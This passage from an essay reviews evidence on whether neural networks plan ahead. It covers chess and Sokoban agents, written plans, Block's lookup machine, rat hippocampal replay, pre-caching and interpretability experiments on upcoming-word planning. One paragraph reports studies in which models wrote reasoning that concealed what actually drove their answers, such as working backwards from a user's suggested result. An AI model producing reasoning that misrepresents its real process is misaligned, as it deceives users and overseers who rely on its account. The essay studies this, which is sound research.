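In winning positions the networks sometimes switched between different ways to finish the game, and in one game a much smaller version than the grandmaster-level one chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three. These mistakes are weak evidence against look-ahead, because the training data had labelled every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, however long it took. A network that detected both checkmates would have had no basis for preferring the shorter one. Ruoss and colleagues solved the problem by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions, so the player that earned the rating had some help from search at the end of games it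 was already winning.

Researchers can also test chess networks in unfamiliar conditions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a network that played Chess960, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order. It lost 63% of these games, compared with 30% of its fast games of standard chess. Its Chess960 opponents were rated about 500 points higher on average, so the extra losses may not mean that it relied on familiar patterns. Even if the opponents had been equally strong, the result would be hard to interpret, because a network that looks ahead also needs to judge the positions it reaches, and shuffled pieces could make those judgements worse.

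The question is harder to settle from behaviour in the chess case than in the raven case, because Ruoss and colleagues trained their network to produce the same estimates as an engine that searches. The more closely the network matches the engine, the fewer differences in behaviour remain to test.

### Extra time in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner may make the puzzle impossible. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on this game through rewards alone, without giving it the rules or a search procedure. The network is recurrent, so it carries some of its activations over from one move to the next.

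Guez and colleagues openly chose a behaviourist test of planning. They doubted that a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly because of its inner workings. They looked for three signs of planning: success on new puzzles, learning from few examples and better results with more time to think. Their network solved 99% of new puzzles at the standard difficulty. It had trained on puzzles with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% on puzzles with seven.

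To test the effect of extra time, Guez and colleagues made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each puzzle while the network kept running. Its success rate on medium-difficulty puzzles rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network did not improve. A later paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), shows one way the extra time helps an agent of the same type. On some puzzles, the agent normally pushed its first box about four steps too early, and standing still for six steps prevented the mistake.

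The network may be using the extra time to extend a plan and correct its errors, as a person who stops to think before pushing a box usually would, or it may only be taking in the puzzle. It processes the board largely through operations that combine each square with its neighbours, so information about a distant wall can take several rounds to reach the square where the agent stands. Guez and colleagues added a shortcut to speed this up, but some delay may remain. A network that had not yet received information about the far side of the board would also push too early and improve with time, even if it never represented a future move. The simpler network's failure to improve does not settle which explanation is right, because it lacked the layout that lets the stronger one process the board as a map.

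Behaviour could narrow this down. If the extra time only spreads information, it should help most on puzzles where the important squares are far apart. If the agent uses the time to extend a plan, it should also help more on puzzles with longer solutions, which is what *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports. However, longer solutions often cover more of the board, so testing the two explanations would require puzzles that separate length from distance. Other researchers have looked for the plan inside the network instead.

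### Plans that a model writes down

Many current language models write out a plan before they act, which no raven or chess network does. They also complete much longer tasks than earlier models could. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, mostly software tasks with checkable answers in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). The figure was about one hour in March 2025.

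Completing a long task does not by itself show foresight. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees for a month by responding only to the current temperature. A model could get through a long programming task in a similar way, by running the tests, fixing whatever fails and running them again. Long tasks are better evidence of foresight when an early decision helps only much later and nothing in between shows whether it was right. For example, a programmer might choose a file format on the first day because of a feature due on the third. The number of hours a task takes does not show how many such decisions it involves.

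A written plan is better evidence, because it describes future steps in words anyone can read. It may even list several options, predict the result of each and give a reason for choosing one, which looks like planning in the strict sense. But models learn from human writing, which is full of plans, so a model could write a plan because people usually write one at that point in a text, and then act for other reasons.

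Studies of written reasoning show that this worry is realistic. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation involving a cosine that it could not work out, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote out steps leading to 4, but internally it had worked backwards from the user's answer to find a value for the cosine that would produce it. On an easier problem, its written steps did match its internal computation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

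These experiments tested older models' explanations of their answers, and a plan for a long task may be different. Reasoning that leaves out one influence can still include others that matter. A model that is hours into a task can also reread its plan and use it to choose the next step. So the evidence gives good reason not to take a written plan at face value, but it does not show that such plans have no effect on what the model does.

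Researchers can test a written plan without examining the model's internals. They can change the plan before the model acts, for instance by swapping two steps or naming a different file, and see whether the model follows the new version. If it does, a description of future steps has shaped its behaviour, which is what minimal foresight requires. To test for choice between options, they could change the predicted result of one option and see whether the model now picks another. This is like activation patching, except that the researcher edits words instead of activations. Any foresight these tests reveal belongs to the model together with its text, since the model may need the text to plan.

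So premise 1 does not hold where a model demonstrably acts on its written plan, and the case for foresight there does not need evidence from inside the model. The premise still holds for much of what networks do without writing anything down. The strongest chess networks choose moves without any written analysis, and *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports no known language model that had reached competition level in chess by reasoning in words as of April 2026. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its couplet about the rabbit without first listing possible rhymes. Even a model that writes a detailed plan has to compute the plan's first line, and the text cannot show whether the model had already settled on a course of action by then.

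## Whether evidence from inside may break the tie

Premise 2 holds that when behaviour cannot decide between an explanation with foresight and one without it, evidence from inside the system may. Morgan's canon seems to conflict with this, since it tells researchers to prefer a lower process whenever that would be enough. But according to *Morgan's Canon* (2019), early misunderstandings led Morgan to refine the canon in 1903. The 1903 version lets researchers explain an activity by higher processes if they "already have independent evidence of the occurrence of these higher processes" in that animal.

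### What counts as independent evidence

Morgan's remarks about human neighbours help explain the exception. A neighbour's kind act may have a higher or a lower motive, and we have good grounds for thinking that people have both sorts. With an animal, we still have to prove that it has the higher faculty at all. Morgan writes that if we had equally good grounds for thinking so, the scientific problem would already be solved.

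The exception permits the higher explanation but doesn't require it. A model that has been shown to plan its rhymes could still produce a particular line out of habit, just as a generous neighbour sometimes acts from self-interest. Evidence that planning produced that particular line would be stronger than the evidence Morgan required.

Morgan accepted evidence from inside the body, but he relied on its resemblance to our own. He was willing to draw conclusions about other vertebrates, whose cerebral hemispheres resemble ours, but not about insects, whose nervous systems are very different. By that standard, he would have declined to judge a neural network too. Interpretability researchers can test what an activation does by changing it, so they don't depend on resemblance.

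Whether an internal finding $I$ breaks a tie depends on how likely it is under each explanation, given the behaviour $B$ that both of them fit:

$\frac{P(F \mid B, I)}{P(N \mid B, I)} = \frac{P(I \mid F, B)}{P(I \mid N, B)} \times \frac{P(F \mid B)}{P(N \mid B)}$

If the middle fraction is close to 1, the finding is of little use. Suppose researchers find "rabbit" features active at the line break in the carrot couplet. We would expect this if the model had already chosen its rhyme. But carrots and rabbits often occur together in text, so the first line might activate those features even if the model had not chosen a rhyme. If suppressing the features changes the ending, the second explanation becomes much harder to defend.

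The way researchers label features can also make the internal evidence less independent. If they called a feature "planned rhyme" because it was active before rhymes, they would be assuming what they wanted to prove. They avoid this by labelling the feature from its activity on other texts before looking at the couplet.

A follower of Morgan may still ask why a mechanism in a network should count as "higher". Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, trace Morgan's case for the canon to two assumptions: an organism with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. The second has a rough counterpart in networks, since training favours whatever improves the score, and look-ahead is unlikely to develop where a shortcut does just as well. The first has no obvious counterpart, so the canon's preference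 for lower processes has less support in networks than in animals. The question about foresight doesn't require ranking mechanisms as higher or lower, however, because the rival explanations differ on whether the system represents something that has not happened yet, and researchers can look for that directly.

### Block's lookup machine

All this assumes that what happens inside a system matters to whether it has foresight. The best-known argument for this kind of assumption is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which is about intelligence. Block imagines a machine built as follows.

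1. Programmers consider every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the number of strings is finite too.
2. They keep the strings that read as conversations in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. To make the replies convincing, they might write them as Block's Aunt Bertha would.
3. A judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
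4. The judge types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

Block's imagined machine replies sensibly to anything a judge might type. Yet he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

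The same argument applies to foresight. A table could in principle list every possible chess position alongside the move that a strong search program would choose. A machine that only looks up moves in this table would sacrifice a pawn for an attack ten moves later, just as the search program would, but nothing in it would represent or predict the attack. No series of games could distinguish the two machines, so anyone who thinks that only one of them looks ahead must accept that internal processes matter.

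One objection is that Block's reasoning would deny intelligence to any machine that people design. He replies that a machine equipped with general methods of learning and problem solving would have intelligence of its own, much as children do even though their parents helped produce it. Another objection is that he is prejudiced in favour of minds like ours. But Block rules out only one kind of process, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent merely because they process information differently. He admits that he cannot say exactly what "richness" of processing intelligence requires.

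Nobody could build the conversation machine. A vocabulary of only a thousand words allows $1000^{100} = 10^{300}$ possible strings of a hundred words, while the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Only a small share of those strings would make sense, but the list would still be impossibly long. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) deny that language models are literally such machines, because the models produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

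Block's example shows that perfect behaviour does not guarantee any particular process, but it gives no reason to suspect that a given network is a lookup table. The more realistic alternatives to foresight are habits and shortcuts that work in most of the cases anyone has tried. Block also describes a shortcut, in which Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, taking Black against one and White against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game. Jones plays brilliantly without needing to look ahead.

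### Why look inside a language model

Behavioural research can sometimes expose a shortcut. Clever Hans, a horse famous in the early twentieth century, answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. Investigators tested him with and without blinders, and with questioners who did or did not know the answers. Without examining his brain, they found that he needed a questioner who knew the answer, because he was reading the questioner's unintended cues.

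Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, argues that inferring abilities from test performance is less reliable for language models. He criticises a study in which Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by psychological tests and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. When a child passes such a test, we already know that children's brains resemble those of adults, for whom the test was a good measure. Evolution and anatomy provide some of the same support for crows. We lack that background for GPT-4, so a good score is weaker evidence of the same ability, particularly as the model was trained on a huge amount of human writing.

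Grzankowski illustrates the alternative with research by Wang and colleagues on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. When a sentence says that John and Mary went shopping and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this to a group of attention components that find the names in the sentence, discard any that occur twice and output the one that remains. Grzankowski regards this as mechanical pattern matching. He suggests that a competent speaker might instead use the fact that John is the giver and that people don't usually give things to themselves.

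The procedure also suggests a test. In "After John and Mary went to the shops, Mary was thirsty, so John gave a bottle of milk to", both names occur twice, so the procedure would rule out both, though a person would still say "Mary". If the model relies mainly on this procedure, it should do worse here. Someone who had seen only the model's correct answers would have had little reason to try such a sentence.

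Internal evidence can also favour the more sophisticated explanation. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to produce legal moves. Statistics about which moves follow which might have been enough for that, but probes could read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered the internal state of a square, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Grzankowski thinks this is a real spark of intelligence, if the result holds up.

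Othello-GPT's internal board represents the current position, though. Millière and Buckner find no evidence that the model uses it to play out future moves, and they note that its choices could come from a sophisticated learned policy. Later research also suggests that the model computes the board with many separate and sometimes conflicting rules. The experiments are good evidence that Othello-GPT tracks the board, but they do not settle whether it has foresight.

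Grzankowski's method requires researchers to say in advance which processes would count as the ability they are looking for. He offers only a hypothesis about linguistic competence, which someone could reject. A hypothesis about foresight could be rejected too, which is one reason to separate prediction from choice before looking inside a network. A researcher who finds a representation of one future word has evidence of prediction, but not of a comparison of several options, even if the researcher calls it "planning".

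### Foresight as a pattern in behaviour

Some philosophers would say that the inside of the system is the wrong place to look. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, distinguishes deep from shallow theories of belief and desire. On deep theories, these are internal states that represent the world and cause behaviour, while on shallow theories they are dispositions of the whole system, more like character traits. A person is conscientious if they reliably act in certain ways, and we don't need to find a conscientiousness module in their brain to say so.

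Dennett's version of the shallow theory starts from three ways of predicting what a system will do. One can apply the laws of physics (the physical stance), assume that the system will work as designed (the design stance), or work out what it ought to believe and want and predict that it will act rationally (the intentional stance). A player facing a chess computer has little choice but to think that it wants the bishop or won't trade its queen for a knight. Dennett holds that a system really does have beliefs if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour, even if those beliefs don't each correspond to something inside it.

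Frankish tried the strategy on ChatGPT 3.5 by asking where the novelist Balzac was married. It answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also said the bride was there that day, and recommended the town to an imaginary Sally who wanted to visit the place where her favourite author was married. Frankish argues that one could have predicted the general content of these answers only by crediting the model with a belief about the wedding. But he sees no reason to credit language models with wanting to inform or advise anyone, since they have no needs. He suggests that their only basic desire is to play a "chat game" of producing suitable replies.

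Applied to foresight, this approach implies that a chess program expects an attack if crediting it with that expectation is the best way to predict its moves. The search program and the lookup table would then both have foresight, because they make the same moves. Internal evidence would have no tie to break, since foresight would consist in the pattern of moves that both machines share.

Dennett recommends the intentional stance only where it gives predictive power that other stances cannot feasibly provide. One could predict that a young squirrel will hoard by saying that it expects winter, but the design stance predicts this just as well, because squirrels evolved to hoard in autumn. By this rule, the hoarding gives no reason to credit the squirrel with foresight.

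Still, the shallow approach changes the question. The lookup table represents no future state, so it does not meet even the minimal definition of foresight, though an opponent may find it useful to pretend that it does. A shallow theorist may prefer to use "foresight" for the pattern, but the two machines would still differ, and researchers would need another word for that difference.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, challenge internal evidence more directly. They start from everyday observations, such as ChatGPT answering questions, and argue that anything that does so must have the beliefs and intentions that answering involves. They then argue that finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a mental state.

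Cappelen and Dever's argument against necessity concerns grammar. They describe a speaker whose brain contains a module with all the rules of the language, but who normally talks using shortcuts, such as recalling an old sentence and swapping some words. In quiet moments, the module checks what the shortcuts produce and corrects them. Cappelen and Dever hold that this person follows the rules of grammar, even though someone who examined the speaker's brain during speech would find only shortcuts. They add that the module could be outside the speaker's head, with other people doing the correcting.

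Whether a system follows a rule of grammar may depend partly on the standard that corrects it. The same claim is less plausible for foresight. Ruoss and colleagues trained their chess network on the estimates of an engine that searches, so search corrected the network in much the same way. But if the network had learned only to recognise promising patterns, it would be odd to say that it looks ahead during a game. Similarly, a person reciting a grandmaster's opening from memory isn't looking ahead.

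Their argument against sufficiency is stronger. Suppose researchers find the image that most excites part of a vision network, and it looks to them like a dog's snout. They conclude that the network detects dogs partly by detecting snouts. But the image is only an arrangement of pixels, and the researchers themselves called it a snout. Cappelen and Dever compare this to discovering that a pattern of neurons in the shape of Argentina lights up whenever you think about Aristotle. That would be bizarre, but it wouldn't show that you were thinking about Argentina.

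Intervention provides a partial answer. If stimulating the Argentina pattern made you talk about Buenos Aires, and suppressing it made you forget the country's capital, we would have a reason besides resemblance to connect it with Argentina. Millière and Buckner set two conditions for representation: the state must carry information about something, and the system must use that information. They add that a representation can be wrong, so we also need a theory of what the state is supposed to indicate, which usually appeals to the learning that selected it. Probes and interventions can test the two conditions but cannot supply the theory. Cappelen and Dever themselves allow that internal findings, combined with further philosophical argument, might support conclusions about thought.

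### What internal evidence can predict

Even a shallow theorist can use internal evidence, because dispositions include what a system would do in situations nobody has tested. An engineer who finds a crack in a beam can tell that it is liable to snap without waiting for it to fail. Similarly, anyone who inspected Block's machine would find that its stored strings cover only an hour of conversation, and could predict that it will have nothing to say in the sixty-first minute. Someone judging only by its excellent conversation so far would expect it to continue.

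The useful predictions for testing foresight are about how behaviour will change when future outcomes change. One proposed test, for example, is to show ravens that the apparatus no longer works. A finding about a system's internals can suggest which outcome to change, and the system's resulting behaviour then tests that finding.

Some philosophers ask for both kinds of evidence. In their account, Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat beliefs and desires as requiring both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They test language models against five conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation:

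- internal states carry information about the world;
- those states affect what the system does;
- the system reasons with them in familiar ways;
- their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent;
- a process of selection, such as training, produced them.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models meet all five. They are less sure about action. Models' behaviour in games suggests planning that beliefs and desires would explain, but Goldstein and Levinstein find this evidence inconclusive, partly because a model's outputs may not be stable enough to count as pursuing goals.

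Minimal foresight does not require a full set of beliefs and desires, so a system could have it and still fail their second test. Their division is still useful, because a representation of the future that affects one output is evidence of foresight on that occasion, but crediting the whole system with foresight takes more evidence.

Premise 2 therefore holds if foresight involves representing the future, as the minimal definition says. It holds in a weaker form for a shallow theorist, for whom internal evidence can help to show how far a pattern in behaviour extends but cannot reveal a hidden fact about foresight.

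### Paths in a rat's hippocampus

Neuroscientists have already tried to settle a question about foresight by looking inside an animal's brain. The hippocampus, a region important for memory, contains place cells, each of which fires most when the animal is in a particular location. By recording many of these cells at once, researchers can work out where a rat is, much as a probe reads information from a network. Sometimes the cells fire in a rapid sequence that traces a path through places where the rat is not.

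Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded such sequences in rats about to cross an open arena to a remembered goal. The sequences tended to run from the rat's current location towards the goal, and they predicted the path the rat would take next, even when that combination of start and goal was new to it. Pfeiffer and Foster argue that in those cases the sequences could support a mechanism for finding a route. A recording of an earlier journey would not explain them, because the rat had never made that journey.

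But similar sequences also occur when no plan is needed. The review *Is there a pilot in the brain?* describes "replay", in which cells that fired during an earlier experience fire again in order, compressed into about 50 to 100 milliseconds. Researchers first observed replay during sleep and often interpret it as a way of strengthening memories. The direction of the sequences doesn't always suggest planning either. Reviewers of *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, a related study of rats, pointed out that forward and reverse sequences were equally common. They would have expected more forward sequences if the activity represented a path to the reward, and urged the researchers to tone down their claims about constructed paths.

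Corballis and Suddendorf once argued together that mental time travel was probably unique to humans. In 2013 Corballis changed his mind, citing activity in the rat hippocampus as evidence that the ability has much older evolutionary roots. Suddendorf replied that there could be continuity between the species without rats having the human ability to imagine and reflect on future events. They disagreed about how much of mental time travel this activity could establish, not about what the cells did, so a more precise recording would not have resolved the dispute.

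The later paper *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice* (Gillespie et al., 2021) raised doubts about the simpler claim that replay guides the next choice. Rats had to use memory to choose where to go, and what they replayed before choosing did not match where they went next. Replay favoured places where they had found rewards and places they had not visited recently, which suggested to the researchers that it helps to maintain memories.

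This shows that inferring a function from content is risky. A sequence that leads to a goal may be a plan, a memory of a rewarding place or both, and a decoder would read the same locations in each case. Pfeiffer and Foster's result still stands, since the tasks were different and the hippocampus may do more than one thing.

To find out what the sequences do, researchers have to intervene on them. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes to an unchanging goal without a working hippocampus. So hippocampal sequences cannot be necessary for every new route, though they might still matter when the goal keeps moving. Disabling a whole brain region is also a crude test, because it removes memories, maps and possible plans together. A more precise test would be to change only the destination of a single sequence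 and see whether the rat goes somewhere else. This is difficult in a rat, but researchers can attempt something very close to it in a neural network.

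## Predicting a future state and planning towards it

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a network need not be planning just because a probe can read its later outputs in advance. Their example is a language model that can only count upwards in even numbers: 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. As it outputs the 4, a probe could read the coming 10 from its activations, because the 4 already determines which numbers will follow. But the model only has to add 2 each time, so it needs no plan to reach 10. Similarly, we can predict where a train will be in ten minutes from its speed and position, even though the train doesn't plan.

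A successful probe is therefore not enough to establish Premise 3, because the representation of a future state must also shape what the system does now. To test this, researchers have to find out why a network contains information about later outputs and what the network does with it.

### How later errors train earlier computation

A language model's loss at position $i$, written $\ell_i$, measures how badly it predicted the next token there. Attention lets later positions draw on earlier activations, so a bad prediction at position 40 may be partly due to what the network computed at position 10. Training adjusts the computation at position 10 to improve both predictions. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, write this as a sum of two terms:

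$\nabla_{\theta} \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \left[ \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_i + \sum_{j=i+1}^{T-1} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j \right]$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss over a text of $T$ tokens. The gradient $\nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$ measures how small changes to the weights at position $i$ would change the loss at position $j$. The weights are the same at every position, and the subscript only marks where the network used them. The first term trains each position to predict its own next token, and the second trains it to help later positions predict theirs. So training can produce computation that helps only with later tokens, even though developers score the model only on next tokens.

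*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why activations at one position might help at a later one. In **pre-caching**, the network computes something that is useless for the current prediction but useful for a later one. With **breadcrumbs**, it computes something that helps the current prediction and also helps later. If a model works out at the word "Dallas" that a text is about Texas, that probably helps it predict both the next word and a word ten places later, so it is a breadcrumb. A rhyme that the model selected at a line break but did not use until the end of the line would be pre-cached.

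To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues trained models without the second term, so that later errors could not adjust earlier computation. They call this myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but training has shaped those only for the predictions made there. Formally, weights $\tilde{\theta}$ are myopic if

$\tilde{\theta} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \ell_i(\tilde{\theta}, \dots, \tilde{\theta}, \theta)$

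The last entry in the brackets is the weights at position $i$, and the others are the weights at earlier positions. The condition says that, given what the earlier positions compute, no other weights would do better overall at the current predictions. The **myopia gap** is how much worse the best myopic model predicts than the best model of any kind:

$\text{myopia gap} = \min_{\tilde{\theta} \in M} \ell(\tilde{\theta}) - \min_{\theta} \ell(\theta)$

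where $\ell$ is the expected loss summed over all positions and $M$ is the set of myopic weights. If the gap is zero, breadcrumbs are enough and pre-caching brings no improvement.

### How much networks pre-cache

Wu and colleagues first designed a task that a small network could hardly do without pre-caching. At each position, the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch. Usually it only has to repeat the number. With probability $p$, the switch is on and it has to output

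$\sin(10x_{n-1}) + \sin(10x_{n-2}) + \dots + \sin(10x_{n-10})$

The network never needs the sine of a number at the position where that number arrives, but it may need it at any of the next ten positions. The easy solution is to compute and store each sine as its number arrives, then add up the last ten when the switch is on. A network that hasn't stored the sines has to compute all ten at once.

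When $p$ is 0.01, there is about a 90% chance that a given sine will never be needed. Even so, a two-layer transformer with ordinary training learned to compute the sines in advance. Its loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for a myopic transformer, which was not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Probes detected the sine of the current number after the first layer and the sines of the previous ten after the second.

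So transformers can learn to prepare for later positions. But the network stored the sine of a number it had already received, and nothing in this result suggests that it represented the later position where that sine would be useful. In the same way, a squirrel storing food for its first winter prepares for a future need without representing it.

The gap was much smaller for ordinary text. When Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, its loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use any earlier activations had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the improvement that earlier text brings, which suggests that models of this size rely mostly on breadcrumbs. In another test, a model used the ordinary model's stored activations but only had to make its own current predictions. Its loss was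 just 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so preparing for later predictions made the ordinary model only slightly less accurate on current ones.

In the Pythia family of language models, the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion. Wu and colleagues started those tests from models already trained in the ordinary way, so part of the gap may come from the difficulty of undoing pre-caching in a short training run. The strongest current models are far larger, and these results don't show how much those models pre-cache.

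If preparing for later tokens competes with predicting the next one, a network should do better when it can do the two jobs separately. Monea and colleagues added a second step after each token, so that the first step stored activations for later positions and the second made the prediction. This lowered the loss by 0.042 in a model with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 in one with 1.7 billion. A control model with the extra step but no separation also improved more at larger sizes, and the advantage over it stayed at about 0.02. The two jobs therefore seem to compete, but there is no sign on this measure that the competition grows with scale.

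A network can also acquire information that is useless for predicting the next token without pre-caching. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes another way this can happen, called circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation it learns for position 40 may also run at position 10, where it isn't useful.

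Rofin and colleagues traced how a transformer trained on Othello moves came to represent the board. The model represented even the squares that didn't affect which moves were legal next, though less accurately than the others. Pre-caching, or computing features for later use, contributed to this (95% interval 0.55 to 3.05 on their scale of influence), but circuit sharing appears to have contributed more (2.93 to 9.91). A model may therefore represent a feature that has no immediate use for reasons other than its later use.

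### Forward and backward planning

The myopia gap is an average over a lot of text, so it cannot show what a model represents while writing a particular sentence. Hanna and Ameisen propose two conditions that a model must meet to count as planning in an individual case. In **forward planning**, an internal representation of a later word or concept causes the model to produce it at least two tokens later. In **backward planning**, the same representation also causes the model to write intervening words that the later word will fit.

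The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" illustrates the difference between forward and backward planning. A model may already have an active representation of Austin when it reaches "Texas". If suppressing that representation stops the model from later producing "Austin", this is forward planning. It is backward planning only if the representation also causes the model to write the intervening word "is". That is unlikely, because "is" would follow whatever the capital was called.

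Premise 3 is that the representation shapes what the system does now, so it requires backward planning. Forward planning alone would show only that the model can store an answer until it is needed.

Backward planning is also different from pre-caching. A model that chooses "an" because "accountant" is coming uses its representation of the noun immediately, so that representation counts as a breadcrumb. The stored sines were pre-cached, but nobody has shown that they involved any representation of the future. The size of the myopia gap therefore does not establish whether a model has foresight.

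### Choosing a word to fit the next one

Hanna and Ameisen tested for backward planning in five open language models from the Qwen-3 family, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In each of three tasks, the model had to write a small grammatical word that depended on the word after it.

| Task | Example prompt | Expected continuation | Success with the less common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | Someone who handles financial records is | an accountant | "an" correct more than 80% of the time at 14 billion parameters, less often in smaller models |
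| is/are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is 1 | "is" always correct from 8 billion parameters |
| el/la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el pulpo | "la" correct at most 60% of the time |

The two smallest models always wrote "a". In the dog task, small models wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". They gave the right number even when the researchers supplied the wrong verb, so they could do the subtraction but did not use the result to choose the verb. The 14-billion-parameter model, by contrast, often changed the number to match the wrong verb. After "is", for example, it tended to answer 1 even when more animals remained.

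Hanna and Ameisen used transcoder features and attribution graphs to see how the successful models chose. In the accountant example, the largest model's features for accountants were already active at the end of the prompt and strengthened other features that promote "an". The researchers counted a feature as representing the coming word if it made that word more likely, or if the word appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most strongly. They could apply this test without assuming that the feature was part of a plan.

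They then switched these features off in cases where a model had correctly written "an", which made "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying the features' activity by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often failed the task. Multiplying the activity of randomly chosen features did not help. When the right answer was "a", neither switching the features off nor amplifying them made much difference, which suggests that "a" is a default and that the coming noun matters mainly when the model has to override it.

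Hanna and Ameisen's results imply that the "accountant" features exert most of their influence through other features, such as those that promote "an". A simpler explanation would be that they promote "an" directly, because the network happens to represent the two in similar ways. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the "accountant" features while holding all the others fixed, which left only their direct effect on the output. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the features hurt as often as it helped.

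The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single expression rather than choosing "an" to fit "accountant". This is less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where switching the features off and boosting them also worked.

It is harder to tell whether the "accountant" features represent a coming word at all. They also respond to accountants in ordinary text, and the prompt describes an accountant, so they might only represent the sentence's topic. A learned link from that topic to "an" would then be enough to produce the right article. Researchers could test this with descriptions that fit both "an accountant" and "a bookkeeper". If the article depends on the coming word, changing which of the two nouns the model is about to write should change the article, even though the topic stays the same.

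The Spanish task produced little evidence of planning. The models had few features for the coming noun, and changing them had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 may not be good enough at Spanish. They found better evidence in Chinese, where a noun determines the measure word between it and a number, like "loaves" in "two loaves of bread". They replaced the features for one sentence's noun with those for another's. In the most successful model, this produced the other noun's measure word 52% of the time, though they had only ten sentences.

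The English results are good evidence that some models use a representation of an upcoming word to choose the word before it. If so, they meet the minimal definition of foresight, but only about two tokens ahead.

### Forming, evaluating and following a plan

Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set a higher standard, which they wrote for an agent that plays Sokoban. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. By their account, an agent is planning if it

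1. forms plans,
2. evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and
3. is guided by them when it acts.

For the first condition, they look for representations of future actions or their effects. For the second, they look for signs that the agent avoids bad plans or improves them. For the third, they change the represented plan and see whether the agent's behaviour follows. Their definition does not require the agent to have a separate model of its environment, as long as it predicts the consequences of its actions somehow. Requiring a separate model would have excluded this agent from the start, because it was built without one.

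The "an accountant" example meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition because the model represents the coming noun and chooses the article to fit. But there is no sign that the model also considered "bookkeeper" or predicted what would follow from either word, so the example does not meet Bush and colleagues' second condition.

They can also disagree in the other direction. A robot that predicts what will happen if it turns left or right, then takes the better option, would count as planning for Bush and colleagues but not for Hanna and Ameisen. It has formed, evaluated and followed a very short plan, but it has not settled on a later action and chosen its present turn to fit.

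The tasks partly explain the difference. In Sokoban, one bad push can make the puzzle impossible, so an agent has good reason to compare routes. Describing an accountant gives a model little to compare. Still, planning in the strict sense includes comparing options, which separates choice from prediction. Backward planning is enough for premise 3 under the minimal definition of foresight, but anyone who thinks foresight requires choice should also ask for evidence that the system compares options.

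Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, also leave evaluation out of their definition of planning. They define it as selecting a later token in advance and generating the words that lead to it, in contrast to improvising one token at a time. On programming tasks, the small model Gemma-2-2B switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next. A model that plans one phrase may therefore improvise a very similar one.

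### Reading a response before the model writes it

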